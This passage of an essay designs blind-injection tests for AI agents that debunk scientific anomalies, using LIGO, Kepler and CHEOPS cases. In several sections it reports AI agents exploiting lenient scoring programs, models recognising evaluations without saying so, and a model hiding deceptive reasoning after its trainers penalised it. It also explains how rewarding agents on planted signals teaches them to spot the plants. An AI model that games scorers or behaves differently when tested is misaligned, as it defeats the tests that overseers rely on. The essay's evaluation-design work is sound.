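Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"*, reports that LIGO's detectors recorded every injection in some of their roughly 200,000 data channels, and that the analysts promised not to look in those channels. A promise is not enough with an AI agent that searches every file it can reach. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that the AI agents in his research system exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually on the first attempt. The organisers should therefore keep the register and the planting software on a computer that neither agent can access. In *Readable Is Not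 Steerable* (2026), the program that loads the test data also opens them only if the researchers have committed their written plan and not changed it since.

The reporting agent must not see the register either. If it knew which anomalies were synthetic, it might not report them, or might describe them differently in the reports that the debunker agent reads. It could also unintentionally pass this information to the debunker agent through any memory or notes they share.

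#### Committing to the contents

The organisers must not be able to change the register after they see the verdicts. LIGO relied on trust and an envelope, but publishing a cryptographic hash of the register before the verdicts would let outsiders check that it hasn't changed. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash later, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) proposes this kind of check to stop forecasters from rewriting their lists once the outcome is known.

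A hash of the register alone might give away the secret. Suppose the agent knows the register's format and that it lists one signal, in one of 10,000 observations and at one of three strengths. A computer could calculate the hashes of all 30,000 possible registers in moments and see which one matched. The organisers prevent this by adding a long random number $r$ to the register $m$ before they calculate the hash:

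$$c = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

The organisers publish $c$ at the start of the test and reveal both $r$ and $m$ at the end. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that such a commitment must be hiding, so that $c$ reveals nothing about the register, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different register that matches it. The organisers should publish a commitment even for a period in which they plant nothing, or the agent could infer from its absence that every anomaly is real.

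*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a hash proves a document has not changed, but not when it was written. Its author relied on dates in a software archive, which come from the author's own computer. An outside organisation should therefore receive and date the hash before the debunker agent sees any cases.

Two ways of cheating remain. The organisers could run ten tests and publish only the one they like, so they should announce each test when it begins. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) has a similar rule for audits of AI research agents. Every audit that researchers start counts against a fixed allowance for error, even if they never finish it. The register could also be wrong. Biwer and colleagues describe a light sensor in LIGO's current detectors that measures what the injection equipment actually did to the mirror. The software equivalent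 is a log that the planting program writes automatically, which would also catch an unrecorded injection like GW070605.

### How often to plant

For each incoming observation, the planting program should decide at random whether to add a signal, an artifact or nothing, so that the agent can't predict from one planted case when the next will come. Measuring a false dismissal rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes 246 planted signals. If the organisers plant signals in only 1% of the claims that the agent judges, it must judge about 24,600 claims.

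With an AI critic, unlike a human one, the organisers can start a fresh copy for every case and delete it afterwards. No copy sees more than one case, so none can notice that half of them are synthetic, and the test might take a day instead of years. This is valid only if the working agent also starts afresh for each case. If it normally keeps notes on earlier claims, the test would measure a different critic from the one in use, and the organisers have to plant synthetic cases slowly among real ones.

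### Opening the register and removing the planted cases

The organisers store each verdict where the agent can no longer edit it, along with a log of the files it opened and the calculations it ran. The surrounding software should produce this log, as in Ganesan's system, which never relies on an agent's own account of its actions. After the last verdict, the organisers open the register and remove the planted cases from the scientific record before scoring any verdicts.

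A planted signal is easy to remove if the organisers never altered the original data. Katsavounidis suggests keeping the signal in a separate stream, which software adds to the instrument's data before the analysts receive it. Afterwards, the organisers switch off that stream and search the original observation again, since the planted signal could have hidden a real one. Thompson and colleagues likewise kept Kepler's planted signals, planted artifacts and real detections in separate tables.

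The copies are harder to find. By the end of the CHEOPS test, a star catalogue may list the star as variable, and a monthly anomaly summary may include it. The debunker agent may also have noted that CHEOPS produces false signals every 6.3 hours. If that note stays in its memory, the agent could cite its own mistake as a precedent for dismissing a real signal. Every file that draws on an observation should carry that observation's identification number, so that the organisers can trace the file and correct it. They should also keep the register permanently and publish it, because somebody may reanalyse the data decades later.

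### Scoring the reasons

The organisers sort rejections of planted signals by the reason the agent gave:

| Reason for rejecting the signal | Example | False dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific cause that the data refute | "The tube's temperature caused it" | Yes |
| Lack of evidence | "A 30 ppm signal is too weak to believe" | Only if the evidence was sufficient |
| Correct discovery that it is synthetic | "It is missing from the images" | No |

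As with human critics, the organisers drop an exposed signal from every agent's results.

The organisers have to decide before the test whether the evidence is sufficient, and record the answer in the register. One reasonable standard is that the signal must be at least five times its uncertainty and the agent must have the records it needs to rule out the usual artifacts. If the uncertainty is 5 ppm, the 30 ppm signal meets the first condition and a 15 ppm signal does not. An agent could correctly dismiss the 15 ppm signal as too weak, but blaming temperature would be a mistake. LIGO's Equinox event would probably have been too weak to meet any such standard.

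The relevant signal strength is again the one in the data the agent received. Biwer and colleagues expected one injection to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.1 at Hanford and 13.4 at Livingston, but the search measured 16.1 and 10.9, with a loud burst of noise at Livingston shortly after the injection.

#### The temperature check

It was reasonable for the debunker agent to suspect temperature. *Identification and Removal of Noise Modes in Kepler Photometry* (Petigura and Marcy, 2012) describes a variation of about 0.1%, or 1,000 ppm, that repeated every three days in Kepler's measurements. Heat from the wheels that steered the telescope had slightly changed its focus. *CHEOPS Precision Phase Curve of the Super-Earth 55 Cnc e* (Morris, Delrez and colleagues, 2021) reports that a star appeared 193 ppm fainter for each degree Celsius that the CHEOPS telescope tube warmed. The tube's temperature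 probably alters the distance between the mirrors, which blurs the image and moves some light across the edge of the circle in which brightness is measured.

Suppose the tube cooled by 0.4 °C in the first 12 hours of the three-day observation, as can happen after the telescope turns to a new star. The star would have appeared to brighten by about 80 ppm. The debunker agent compared temperature with brightness over all three days, found a correlation and stopped there. The correlation was real, but it came from the first 12 hours and was unrelated to the repeating signal.

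*CHEOPS in-flight performance* (2024) supplies what the agent needed to check its explanation. It identifies the most useful temperature sensor and gives a correction,

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F_{\text{measured}} \times (1 + \beta\,\Delta T),$$

where $F$ is the brightness, $\Delta T$ is the difference between the sensor's reading and −12 °C, and $\beta$ is 200 ppm per degree for the standard circle, which has a radius of 25 pixels. To produce a 30 ppm variation, the tube would have to warm and cool by 0.15 °C every 6.3 hours. In the example, the sensor shows a variation of only 0.01 °C at that period, enough for 2 ppm. The correction removes the 80 ppm rise and leaves the repeating signal almost untouched. A delay between the heating and its effect would change the timing of the variation but would not make it 15 times larger.

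The agent could object that the sensor is in the wrong place. The organisers can answer this without the sensor, because $\beta$ depends on the size of the circle. A change of focus affects the measurement more in a larger circle, whereas real variation in the star changes the measurement by the same proportion in every circle.

| Radius of circle (pixels) | $\beta$ (ppm per °C) | Variation if temperature is the cause | Variation if the star varies | Measured in the example |
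|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 140 | 21 ppm | 30 ppm | 29 ppm |
| 25 | 200 | 30 ppm | 30 ppm | 30 ppm |
| 30 | 330 | 50 ppm | 30 ppm | 31 ppm |
| 40 | 400 | 60 ppm | 30 ppm | 28 ppm |

The largest circle alone rules out the agent's explanation, because its uncertainty is about 5 ppm. Other temperature effects are still possible, since heat in the electronics might change all of the circles equally. But the agent blamed the tube, and the organisers only have to refute the cause it named. They count this as a false dismissal with a specific false cause. They also note that the agent proposed a good test, the search for a 6.3-hour temperature cycle, but never ran it. For the matching artifact, the sensor shows the full 0.15 °C and the variation grows from 21 to 60 ppm, so the same explanation is correct.

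Astronomers often check neighbouring stars as well. Greiveldinger, Garnavich and colleagues (2023), in *A Surprising Periodicity Detected During a Super-outburst of V844 Herculis by TESS*, found an unexpected signal that repeated every 29 minutes. They examined two dozen stars on the same detector and found nothing similar at that period. They also traced the signal to the star's position in the images and found it in observations that amateur astronomers had archived in 2006. They concluded that the signal was real.

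However, a clean neighbouring star is weaker evidence than the comparison of circles. *Searching for Short-Timescale Variability in the Ultraviolet with the GALEX gPhoton Archive* (2018) describes an instrument artifact that did not appear in every star in the field, and Kepler's three-day variation had opposite signs at the centre and the edge of the field. A second telescope would provide better evidence, but no signal planted in CHEOPS data could pass that check, so the organisers need the verdict before anybody observes the star with another telescope.

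#### Testing the scoring program

Novák and colleagues checked their scoring with deliberately flawed and cheating submissions. Organisers can do the same with a few imitation critics, one that always blames temperature, another that accepts everything, and a third that leaves every case unresolved. If the scoring program rates any of them highly, it has a fault. This check takes little time, and the fault can be basic. In one of Ganesan's fully automated runs, an agent wrote a scoring program that scored in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught it.

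### Wasted follow-up and accidental publication

Blind injections took a lot of work at LIGO. Besides the telescope searches for the Big Dog, members of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration drafted three papers and prepared data and teaching materials for release. Katsavounidis says the exercises were very helpful but took up a lot of people's time and disrupted publication schedules. He recommends a short test period, fixed in advance, and a quick reveal even if the findings are less than perfect. By 2016 LIGO had no plans for further blind injections, according to Biwer and colleagues.

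Verdicts from an AI agent are much cheaper. Ganesan's agents searched TESS data for new planets at a total model cost of about $58. Most of the expense of a debunker test would come from building good cases and from any follow-up they trigger. If the agent accepts 80 of 100 planted signals and each acceptance leads to two hours of telescope time, the test wastes 160 hours.

To avoid this, a register keeper who takes no part in the analysis can check every accepted anomaly before anyone spends money on it. The keeper should hold all follow-up requests for the same time, such as a day, and cancel those for planted signals. If real requests went through at once, an agent could recognise a planted signal by the delay. A day's delay makes no difference when observing a star that varies steadily. For an explosion that fades within hours, the organisers must either let the follow-up go ahead and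 accept the waste, or leave such events out of the test.

Publication needs a stricter barrier. LIGO's physicists opened the envelope before they submitted anything, but AI agents can send alerts, update databases and post papers without waiting for a meeting. The software that publishes their work should therefore require the register keeper's approval each time. Making data available for outsiders to download should require the same approval, because they can't know that a test is under way.

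At least two people should hold the register and the random number, in case one leaves or loses their copy. The organisers should also announce a date on which they will open the register even if the test is unfinished. If a planted signal becomes public before then, they should publish its entry immediately, even if that ends the test, since other astronomers may already be observing the star.

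## How critics change when they expect planted signals or are rewarded on them

A blind injection test can change the critic it is supposed to measure. People who suspect that a signal is fake may put less work into investigating it, and people who see many planted signals may become more willing to accept the next one. An AI agent may learn to recognise the planted signals, especially if its reward depends on them, while still dismissing natural anomalies.

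### Suspicion at LIGO

LIGO's physicists worked on the Big Dog for six months knowing that it might be a fake. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein write that this "really messed with our minds", because they were working harder than ever on what could turn out to be a joke. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes the temptation for a physicist woken by an alert to decide that it was probably a blind injection and get some sleep, instead of staying up all night with the event. If the signal was real and telescopes had to look for a flash within hours, going back to bed would have done as much harm as a false dismissal.

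In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins considers whether such suspicions made the physicists less diligent about the Equinox event, and reports that they mostly managed to suspend their disbelief. His opinion is valuable because he followed the whole argument, but he had no comparison group working on a similar signal with no possibility of an injection.

Kanner and Weinstein think the injections made their colleagues more open-minded. They argue that physicists who were eager for a discovery had a reason to be cautious, and those who doubted that the detectors could pick anything up had to accept that they might. The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A physicist who is sure that the detectors are too weak to register a real wave needn't change their mind, because blind injection gives them one more ordinary way to explain any strong signal.

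#### Was GW150914 a fake?

The possibility that the signal was planted came up at once when LIGO recorded GW150914, the first detected gravitational wave, on 14 September 2015. The upgraded detectors were still in an engineering run, four days before observations were due to start, and LIGO had not appointed a blind injection team. A member of the 2010 blind injection team said so on a conference call within hours. His colleagues doubted him because he had been sworn to secrecy in 2010, so they asked to look at the data channel reserved for blind injections and found nothing in it.

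The LIGO team then had to consider whether someone had made a rogue injection, out of spite or as a prank. *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection* (Evans, 2015) goes through the ways someone could have done this, and an internal LIGO report (2015) describes the checks.

| Way to fake the signal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or blind injection | No trace in the injection channels, and the staff had not yet calculated the filters they needed to inject a signal at Livingston |
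| Unrecorded injection through the control computers | The signal at each point in the control system matched the light reaching the sensors, with nothing added on the way |
| Altered data files | A forger would have had to change more than 20 related channels consistently, in several copies at several sites |
| Malicious code | The staff checked the code for anomalies, but by mid-October had not read it through for hidden instructions |
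| A device wired to the electronics | Inspectors found nothing connected |

The last row was the least secure. Staff looking for places where a forger could add a signal found that the monitors on one of the units that push the mirrors could not detect a signal this small. The unit also had test sockets that were always active. The best evidence that nobody had used them was a visual inspection, done at Livingston eight days after the event and at Hanford fifteen days after it. Evans imagines a forger hiding an iPod inside the unit at each site. The forger would have needed hours alone with the equipment to install it and more hours to remove it. Evans concludes that faking the signal was not impossible, but would have required "an internal conspiracy of our most knowledgeable people".

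Some people were suspicious of LIGO's signal because it looked too perfect. Evans replied that they would surely have been more suspicious if it had not matched general relativity. A critic who treats good and bad matches as equally strong signs of forgery can't learn anything from the signal's shape. LIGO settled the matter by tracing how the signal had entered the data, which it could do because its equipment records injections automatically. Organisers of a planting program could likewise use an automatic log to prove that a signal is not one of theirs.

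### The hospital that expected impostors

Critics who expect fakes can also see them where there are none. The best-known example comes from *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (Rosenhan, 1973). In the famous part of the study, eight healthy people got themselves admitted to twelve psychiatric hospitals by saying they heard voices, and according to Rosenhan no member of staff found them out. The staff of another hospital heard about this and doubted it could happen to them. Rosenhan told them that one or more impostors would try to get in during the next three months, and asked them to rate how likely each patient was to be an impostor on a ten-point scale.

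Rosenhan sent no impostors, but for 41 of the 193 patients the staff rated (21%), at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was one. Twenty-three patients were suspected by at least one psychiatrist, and 19 by both a psychiatrist and another staff member.

The figure of 41 sounds worse than it is, because several people rated each patient. If five people rate each patient, and each of them wrongly suspects a random 5%, at least one of the five will suspect

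$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of the patients. The 19 are harder to explain in this way. With one psychiatrist among the five, chance would produce a joint suspicion of only about 2 patients in 193, so the staff probably agreed to some extent on who looked like an impostor, or had talked to each other. Rosenhan did not measure how often they had suspected patients before his warning. He also admits that some of the 19 may really have been healthy. And since all 193 had been admitted for treatment, the ratings do not show that the staff turned anyone away.

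There are also serious doubts about Rosenhan himself. *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis*, by the psychiatrist Spitzer (1976), attacked the study's methods and called it "pseudoscience presented as science". *Rosenhan revisited* (Scull, 2023) calls it a successful scientific fraud, based on records that the journalist Susannah Cahalan uncovered. Cahalan's verdict is somewhat milder, according to the New York Journal of Books review of her book, *The Great Pretender*. Rosenhan did not name the hospital that expected impostors, so its figures are hard to check. They are better treated as an example of what could happen than as a measurement of how often it does.

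The design is still useful because organisers who announce a test and then plant nothing can count how often a critic mistakes natural anomalies for planted ones. If the count is high, the announcement is causing the critic to discard real data.

### When targets are rare

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If this also applies to critics, a test in which half of the cases are planted signals will overstate how well they detect genuine effects in ordinary work, where such effects are rare.

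Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists, in effect by blind injection. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms under invented names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's routine breast screening. This raised the share of scans showing cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session of about three hours.

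| | Routine work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Threshold $c$ | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows follow from the first two by the formulas for sensitivity and threshold. In the test session, the radiologists were more willing to call a scan abnormal, and they also seem to have been somewhat better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were certainly visible.

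Besides the difference in frequency, the radiologists in the test session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, in which case the real effect of frequency is larger than the measured one. That is plausible, but people also tend to try harder when they know they are being scored. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people perform better on an obvious test than in ordinary work, but weaker evidence that frequency is the reason.

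The frequency effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to wandering attention, which probably isn't a problem for an AI agent that judges one case and then stops.

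#### Planting targets to keep people alert

Planting more targets might help if people miss them because they seldom see one. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That remedy, a burst of frequent targets with feedback after each answer, also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan.

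*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The researchers added 50 trials with a planted T throughout the task and told the students after each one where the T had been. The students then found more of the Ts that were not planted, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

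Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the improvement came from students looking at more of the targets. The share they failed to look at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not significantly reduce how often they looked straight at a target and still answered that there was none. This second error is closer to a false dismissal, so planted signals may improve a critic's judgement less than the overall results suggest.

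#### Why a sensible critic also changes

A critic who never gets tired or bored should still become stricter when genuine effects are rare. If $h$ is the share of claims that are genuine, and the critic considers both kinds of error equally bad, it makes the fewest mistakes (in the simple model with equal spreads) by setting its threshold at

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

Critic A from the earlier comparison has a sensitivity of 2.49. If half of the claims are genuine, the critic's best threshold is zero, and it dismisses 11% of genuine effects. If 2% are genuine, the best threshold is about 1.56, and it dismisses about 63% of genuine effects. The critic reasons correctly in both cases, but an organiser who planted enough signals to make up half of the cases would report a dismissal rate of 11%, when the rate in the critic's ordinary work is almost six times as high.

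A fresh copy of an AI agent can't learn from experience that the test contains an unusual number of genuine effects, but it can still learn this from its instructions. When models judged whether an AI had written a text, telling them what share of the texts were AI-written usually shifted their thresholds. Organisers should therefore tell fresh copies the same thing about how common genuine effects are as they tell the working agent, even though it is false for the test.

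### AI models that recognise a test

Human critics usually have to guess whether a case is planted. Language models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use, and they often don't mention it. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An organiser who only read the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising evaluations.

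In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal activity, to six open models. At the best layer, the probe distinguished test questions from real users' messages clearly better than chance in every model. This separation was present before fine-tuning and became stronger during it. In at least 93.9% of their answers, the models gave no sign of having noticed a test. The probe's success doesn't prove that the models were thinking about tests, since benchmark questions and everyday messages also differ in style and subject, and the probe could pick up some of those differences.

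Nobody can yet reliably detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning it in its reasoning. They tried several current methods of predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. The model added the sign to its answers to almost every multiple-choice exam question and to its responses in about 15% of real users' conversations, but in almost none of the simulated agent tasks. A debunker agent working on real telescope files may therefore be less likely to suspect a test than a model answering exam questions, but one artificially trained model is weak evidence for this.

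#### What gives a test away

Tests are harder to recognise when they are built from real material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The model labelled these conversations as tests about as often as it did real traffic, and much less often than it did handwritten tests. Blind injection has the same advantage, because almost everything in the data is real.

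The test environment has to be realistic too. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a kind of cheating with a calculator tool, which was 21 times as common in real use as in the simulation. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. The test copy of a debunker agent therefore needs the same tools, files and delays as the working copy. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures realism by showing a judge one synthetic and one real transcript and asking which is more likely to come from a test. Organisers could make the same comparison for the complete record of a debunker's session, as well as for the planted signal.

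*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment from clues in the task, and warns that the second kind may be unavoidable. Some situations, such as striking anomalies, are so unusual that a model can reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. Suppose 10,000 claims include 10 natural effects strong enough to convince anybody, and the organisers plant 100 more like them. A convincing signal then has a 91% chance of being planted, and an agent that knows the rough numbers can work this out even if the imitation is perfect.

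#### What recognition does to the result

Suppose an agent recognises a share $r$ of the planted signals and accepts all of those, while it dismisses a share $d$ of the signals that it takes for natural. The organisers will measure a false dismissal rate of

$$(1-r)\,d.$$

If $d$ is 40% and the agent recognises half of the planted signals, the organisers will report 20%. If it recognises all of them, they will report zero, and the test will provide no information about natural anomalies.

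In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) calculate how much this matters for safety tests. They imagine an AI that has a 50% chance of being malicious and, if malicious, would misbehave in 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious AI can tell tests from real use and behaves well in every test, passing them leaves the chance at 50%. The argument applies to any agent that behaves differently in tests, even if it has no bad intentions.

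Organisers can roughly estimate $r$ by asking a separate copy of the agent to tell planted cases from natural ones. If the copy does no better than chance, the working agent probably doesn't recognise planted cases either, unless the copy is hiding its ability. If the copy does well, this shows only that recognition is possible, since the working agent may not consider the question unless asked. Organisers shouldn't penalise an agent for writing that a case looks like a test. Kovařík and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that hid its deceptive reasoning but kept the behaviour after its trainers penalised the reasoning.

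### Rewarding an agent for its dismissals

The problem gets worse when the agent's reward depends on planted signals. Organisers may want to reward a debunker agent for every dismissal and penalise it whenever the dismissed claim turns out to be planted, because planted signals are the only ones they can be sure are genuine.

Let $G$ be the agent's gain for a dismissal and $L$ its loss if the dismissed claim proves to be planted, in which case it doesn't receive $G$. Let $h$ now be the probability, after the agent has looked at the evidence, that a particular claim is genuine, counting planted signals as genuine. A share $s$ of the genuine claims are planted. The claim is then planted with probability $hs$, and dismissing it pays when

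$$G(1 - hs) > L\,hs.$$

The organisers presumably want the agent to dismiss claims that are probably artifacts and accept those that are probably genuine, so that it is indifferent when $h$ is 0.5. Solving for the loss gives

$$L = G\,\frac{1 - 0.5s}{0.5s}.$$

| Share of genuine claims that are planted, $s$ | Loss that makes the agent indifferent at $h = 0.5$ | Loss below which it dismisses everything |
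|---|---|---|
| 100% | $G$ | 0 |
| 40% | $4G$ | $1.5G$ |
| 10% | $19G$ | $9G$ |
| 1% | $199G$ | $99G$ |

If every genuine claim is planted, a loss $L$ equal to the gain $G$ is enough. If only 40% are planted, the loss must be four times the gain, because the agent isn't penalised for dismissing the other 60%. If $L$ were still equal to $G$ in that case, the agent would do best by dismissing every claim, including those it is certain are genuine. The last column uses $h = 1$.

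#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent maximises its average reward and gets no reward for accepting a claim or leaving it unresolved, whether or not that was right. It also assumes that nobody ever discovers that a natural effect was wrongly dismissed, which is nearly true in most fields. It leaves out planted artifacts, and it assumes that the agent knows $s$ and that $s$ is the same for every kind of claim.

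That last assumption is the most fragile. Suppose the organisers set the loss at $199G$ because 1% of genuine claims are planted overall. Suppose also that they plant mostly one kind of signal, so that half of the genuine claims of that kind are planted. The agent then does best to accept any claim of that kind with more than a 1% chance of being genuine. For kinds of effect that the organisers never plant, $s$ is zero, and the agent always does best to dismiss the claim.

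Recognising planted signals has the same result. Let $s$ be 40% and $L$ be $4G$, as in the second row, and suppose that the agent recognises half of the planted signals. Among the genuine claims it doesn't recognise, only 25% are planted. It now does best by dismissing any unrecognised claim that has less than an 80% chance of being genuine. If it recognises every planted signal, it will accept those and dismiss everything else, and increasing $L$ won't change that, because the agent never dismisses a planted signal.

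#### Paying only for known cases

A better scheme doesn't pay for dismissals that nobody has checked. The organisers plant artifacts as well as signals, and the agent gains $G$ only when a claim it dismisses proves to be a planted artifact. If a share $t$ of artifacts are planted, dismissal pays when

$$G(1-h)\,t > L\,hs.$$

If the organisers plant the same share of both, so that $t = s$, the shares cancel and the agent should dismiss a claim when $h$ is below $G/(G+L)$. When $L = G$, this threshold is 0.5, however rare the planted cases are. An agent that recognises planted cases can still cheat, but it no longer earns anything by dismissing natural anomalies. Most of its work goes unrewarded, however, so it will need many cases to learn from.

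Rewards affect people in a similar situation, searching for rare targets, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the reward for finding them was higher, but that how often a target appeared mattered more.

### Why planted signals for measurement must stay out of training

An agent can end up following these inequalities without working them out, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. Under the first scheme, the agent loses reward when it dismisses a planted signal and gains reward when it dismisses anything else, including a natural effect. Any feature that distinguishes planted signals, such as a round frequency or slightly smooth noise, therefore predicts when dismissal will lose reward. An agent that uses the feature gets more reward, so training strengthens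 the habit. After enough rounds, the organisers have trained a detector of planted signals when they meant to train a critic that is fair to genuine effects.

Kovařík and colleagues describe a case that involved no reasoning. Researchers evolved simple digital organisms and wanted to keep them from copying themselves too quickly, so they measured each one's copying rate in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly everywhere except in those episodes.

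An agent trained this way will do very well on more planted signals of the same kind. Suppose it dismissed 40% of both planted and natural effects before training, and now dismisses 5% of planted effects but still 40% of natural ones. A test using planted signals from the same software would show a large improvement, even though the agent is no better on natural effects. Keeping some of those signals out of training and using them for the test would not help, because they share the flaws the agent has learned to spot.

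The organisers therefore need a separate set of signals for measurement, preferably made by different people using different software, and must not reward the agent for its results on it. If the agent dismisses 5% of signals like those in its training and 35% of equally strong signals from the separate set, it has probably learned to recognise the first kind. If both rates are low, the improvement may be real, although both teams could have made the same mistake in creating their signals, and the agent could have learned to recognise it.

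Measurement signals can also get into training by accident. An organiser who tries 20 versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the lowest false dismissal rate has used the test as a weak reward. A published register of old planted signals may end up in the next model's training data, so the organisers should make new signals for each test.

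## Whether results on planted signals carry over to unforeseen effects

One objection applies even if a critic cannot recognise the planted signals. Organisers can plant only effects they can describe, but the most important anomalies may fit no description that anyone has yet, and how a critic treats describable effects may be weak evidence of how it treats the rest. If so, a critic could dismiss only 2% of planted signals and still dismiss every discovery that would change its field.

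Organisers can plant only signals they can describe, but they don't need to know what would cause them. They can make a star appear to brighten every 6.3 hours, for example, without knowing what would make a real star do so. The need to describe the signal is therefore a much stronger objection for unfamiliar signals than for familiar signals with unfamiliar causes. Fast radio bursts, which astronomers doubted for years, were a familiar kind of signal.

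### Fast radio bursts

Free electrons in space slow radio waves slightly, and they slow low frequencies more than high ones. A short pulse from a distant source therefore arrives as a downward sweep in frequency. The delay in milliseconds between a high frequency and a low one, both in gigahertz, is about

$$\Delta t = 4.15\,\mathrm{DM}\left(\frac{1}{\nu_{\text{low}}^2} - \frac{1}{\nu_{\text{high}}^2}\right),$$

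where DM, the dispersion measure, represents the number of electrons along the way. Astronomers had used this formula for decades on pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars that emit regular pulses.

Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, reported a single burst in old data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Its dispersion measure was 375, which gives a delay of about 355 milliseconds across the telescope's band. The Milky Way could account for only about 25 of the 375, so the source seemed to be far outside the galaxy, perhaps 3 billion light years away.

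The Parkes telescope observed 13 patches of sky at once, with separate beams. Bailes (2022), in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts*, explains that the burst overloaded the beam closest to the source, where a program for removing interference discarded the signal and replaced it with synthetic data. The astronomers found the burst only because neighbouring beams had also picked it up.

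Leaving the burst unresolved was reasonable in 2007. The sweep followed the formula closely, which no known artifact did. But 90 hours of observing the same spot revealed no second burst. The burst was also over 100 times stronger than the search required, and faint sources normally outnumber bright ones, so Bailes would have expected perhaps dozens of fainter bursts in the same data. The search found none, possibly in part because it stopped at a dispersion measure of 500. A later search of the same data found a burst at 1187.

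#### Perytons

Doubt became more reasonable in 2010, when Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues reported 16 pulses in other Parkes data, with delays clustered around 360 milliseconds, in *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*. These pulses appeared in all 13 beams at once and only in daylight, so they came from Earth. The team, which included two discoverers of the Lorimer burst, named them perytons.

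The similar delays were only modest evidence that the Lorimer burst was a peryton. Perytons clustered near a dispersion measure of 400. If genuine bursts were equally likely to have any dispersion measure up to 500, about 16% would fall within 10% of 400, so the match favoured a peryton by a factor of about six at most. The beam pattern favoured a genuine burst, because the signal was clear in only three beams, with the relative strengths expected from a point in the sky. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues reasonably called the burst's origin inconclusive. They were right that perytons were terrestrial, but wrongly argued that the source was more than 4 kilometres from the telescope.

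In 2013 it stopped being reasonable to explain every burst as a peryton. *A Population of Fast Radio Bursts at Cosmological Distances* (Thornton, Stappers and colleagues, 2013) reported four more bursts, with dispersion measures from 553 to 1103. Each appeared in a single beam, and three were less than a third as wide as any known peryton. In the brightest, the delay varied with frequency to the power −2.003 ± 0.006, consistent with the −2 that the formula requires.

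All of these bursts still came from Parkes, so some doubt was still reasonable. In *Giant Sparks at Cosmological Distances?*, Kulkarni, Ofek and colleagues (2014) explored the idea that perytons and fast radio bursts both arise in the atmosphere, at different heights, and argued that the Lorimer burst "may be a Peryton". They also said that detecting a burst with an interferometer (a set of linked telescopes) at least a kilometre across would prove them wrong about the bursts. A debunker agent should likewise state what evidence would refute its doubts. Within months, *Fast Radio Burst Discovered in the Arecibo Pulsar ALFA Survey* (2014) reported a burst in a single beam of a telescope in Puerto Rico, so a local fault at Parkes could not explain all the bursts.

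#### The microwave ovens

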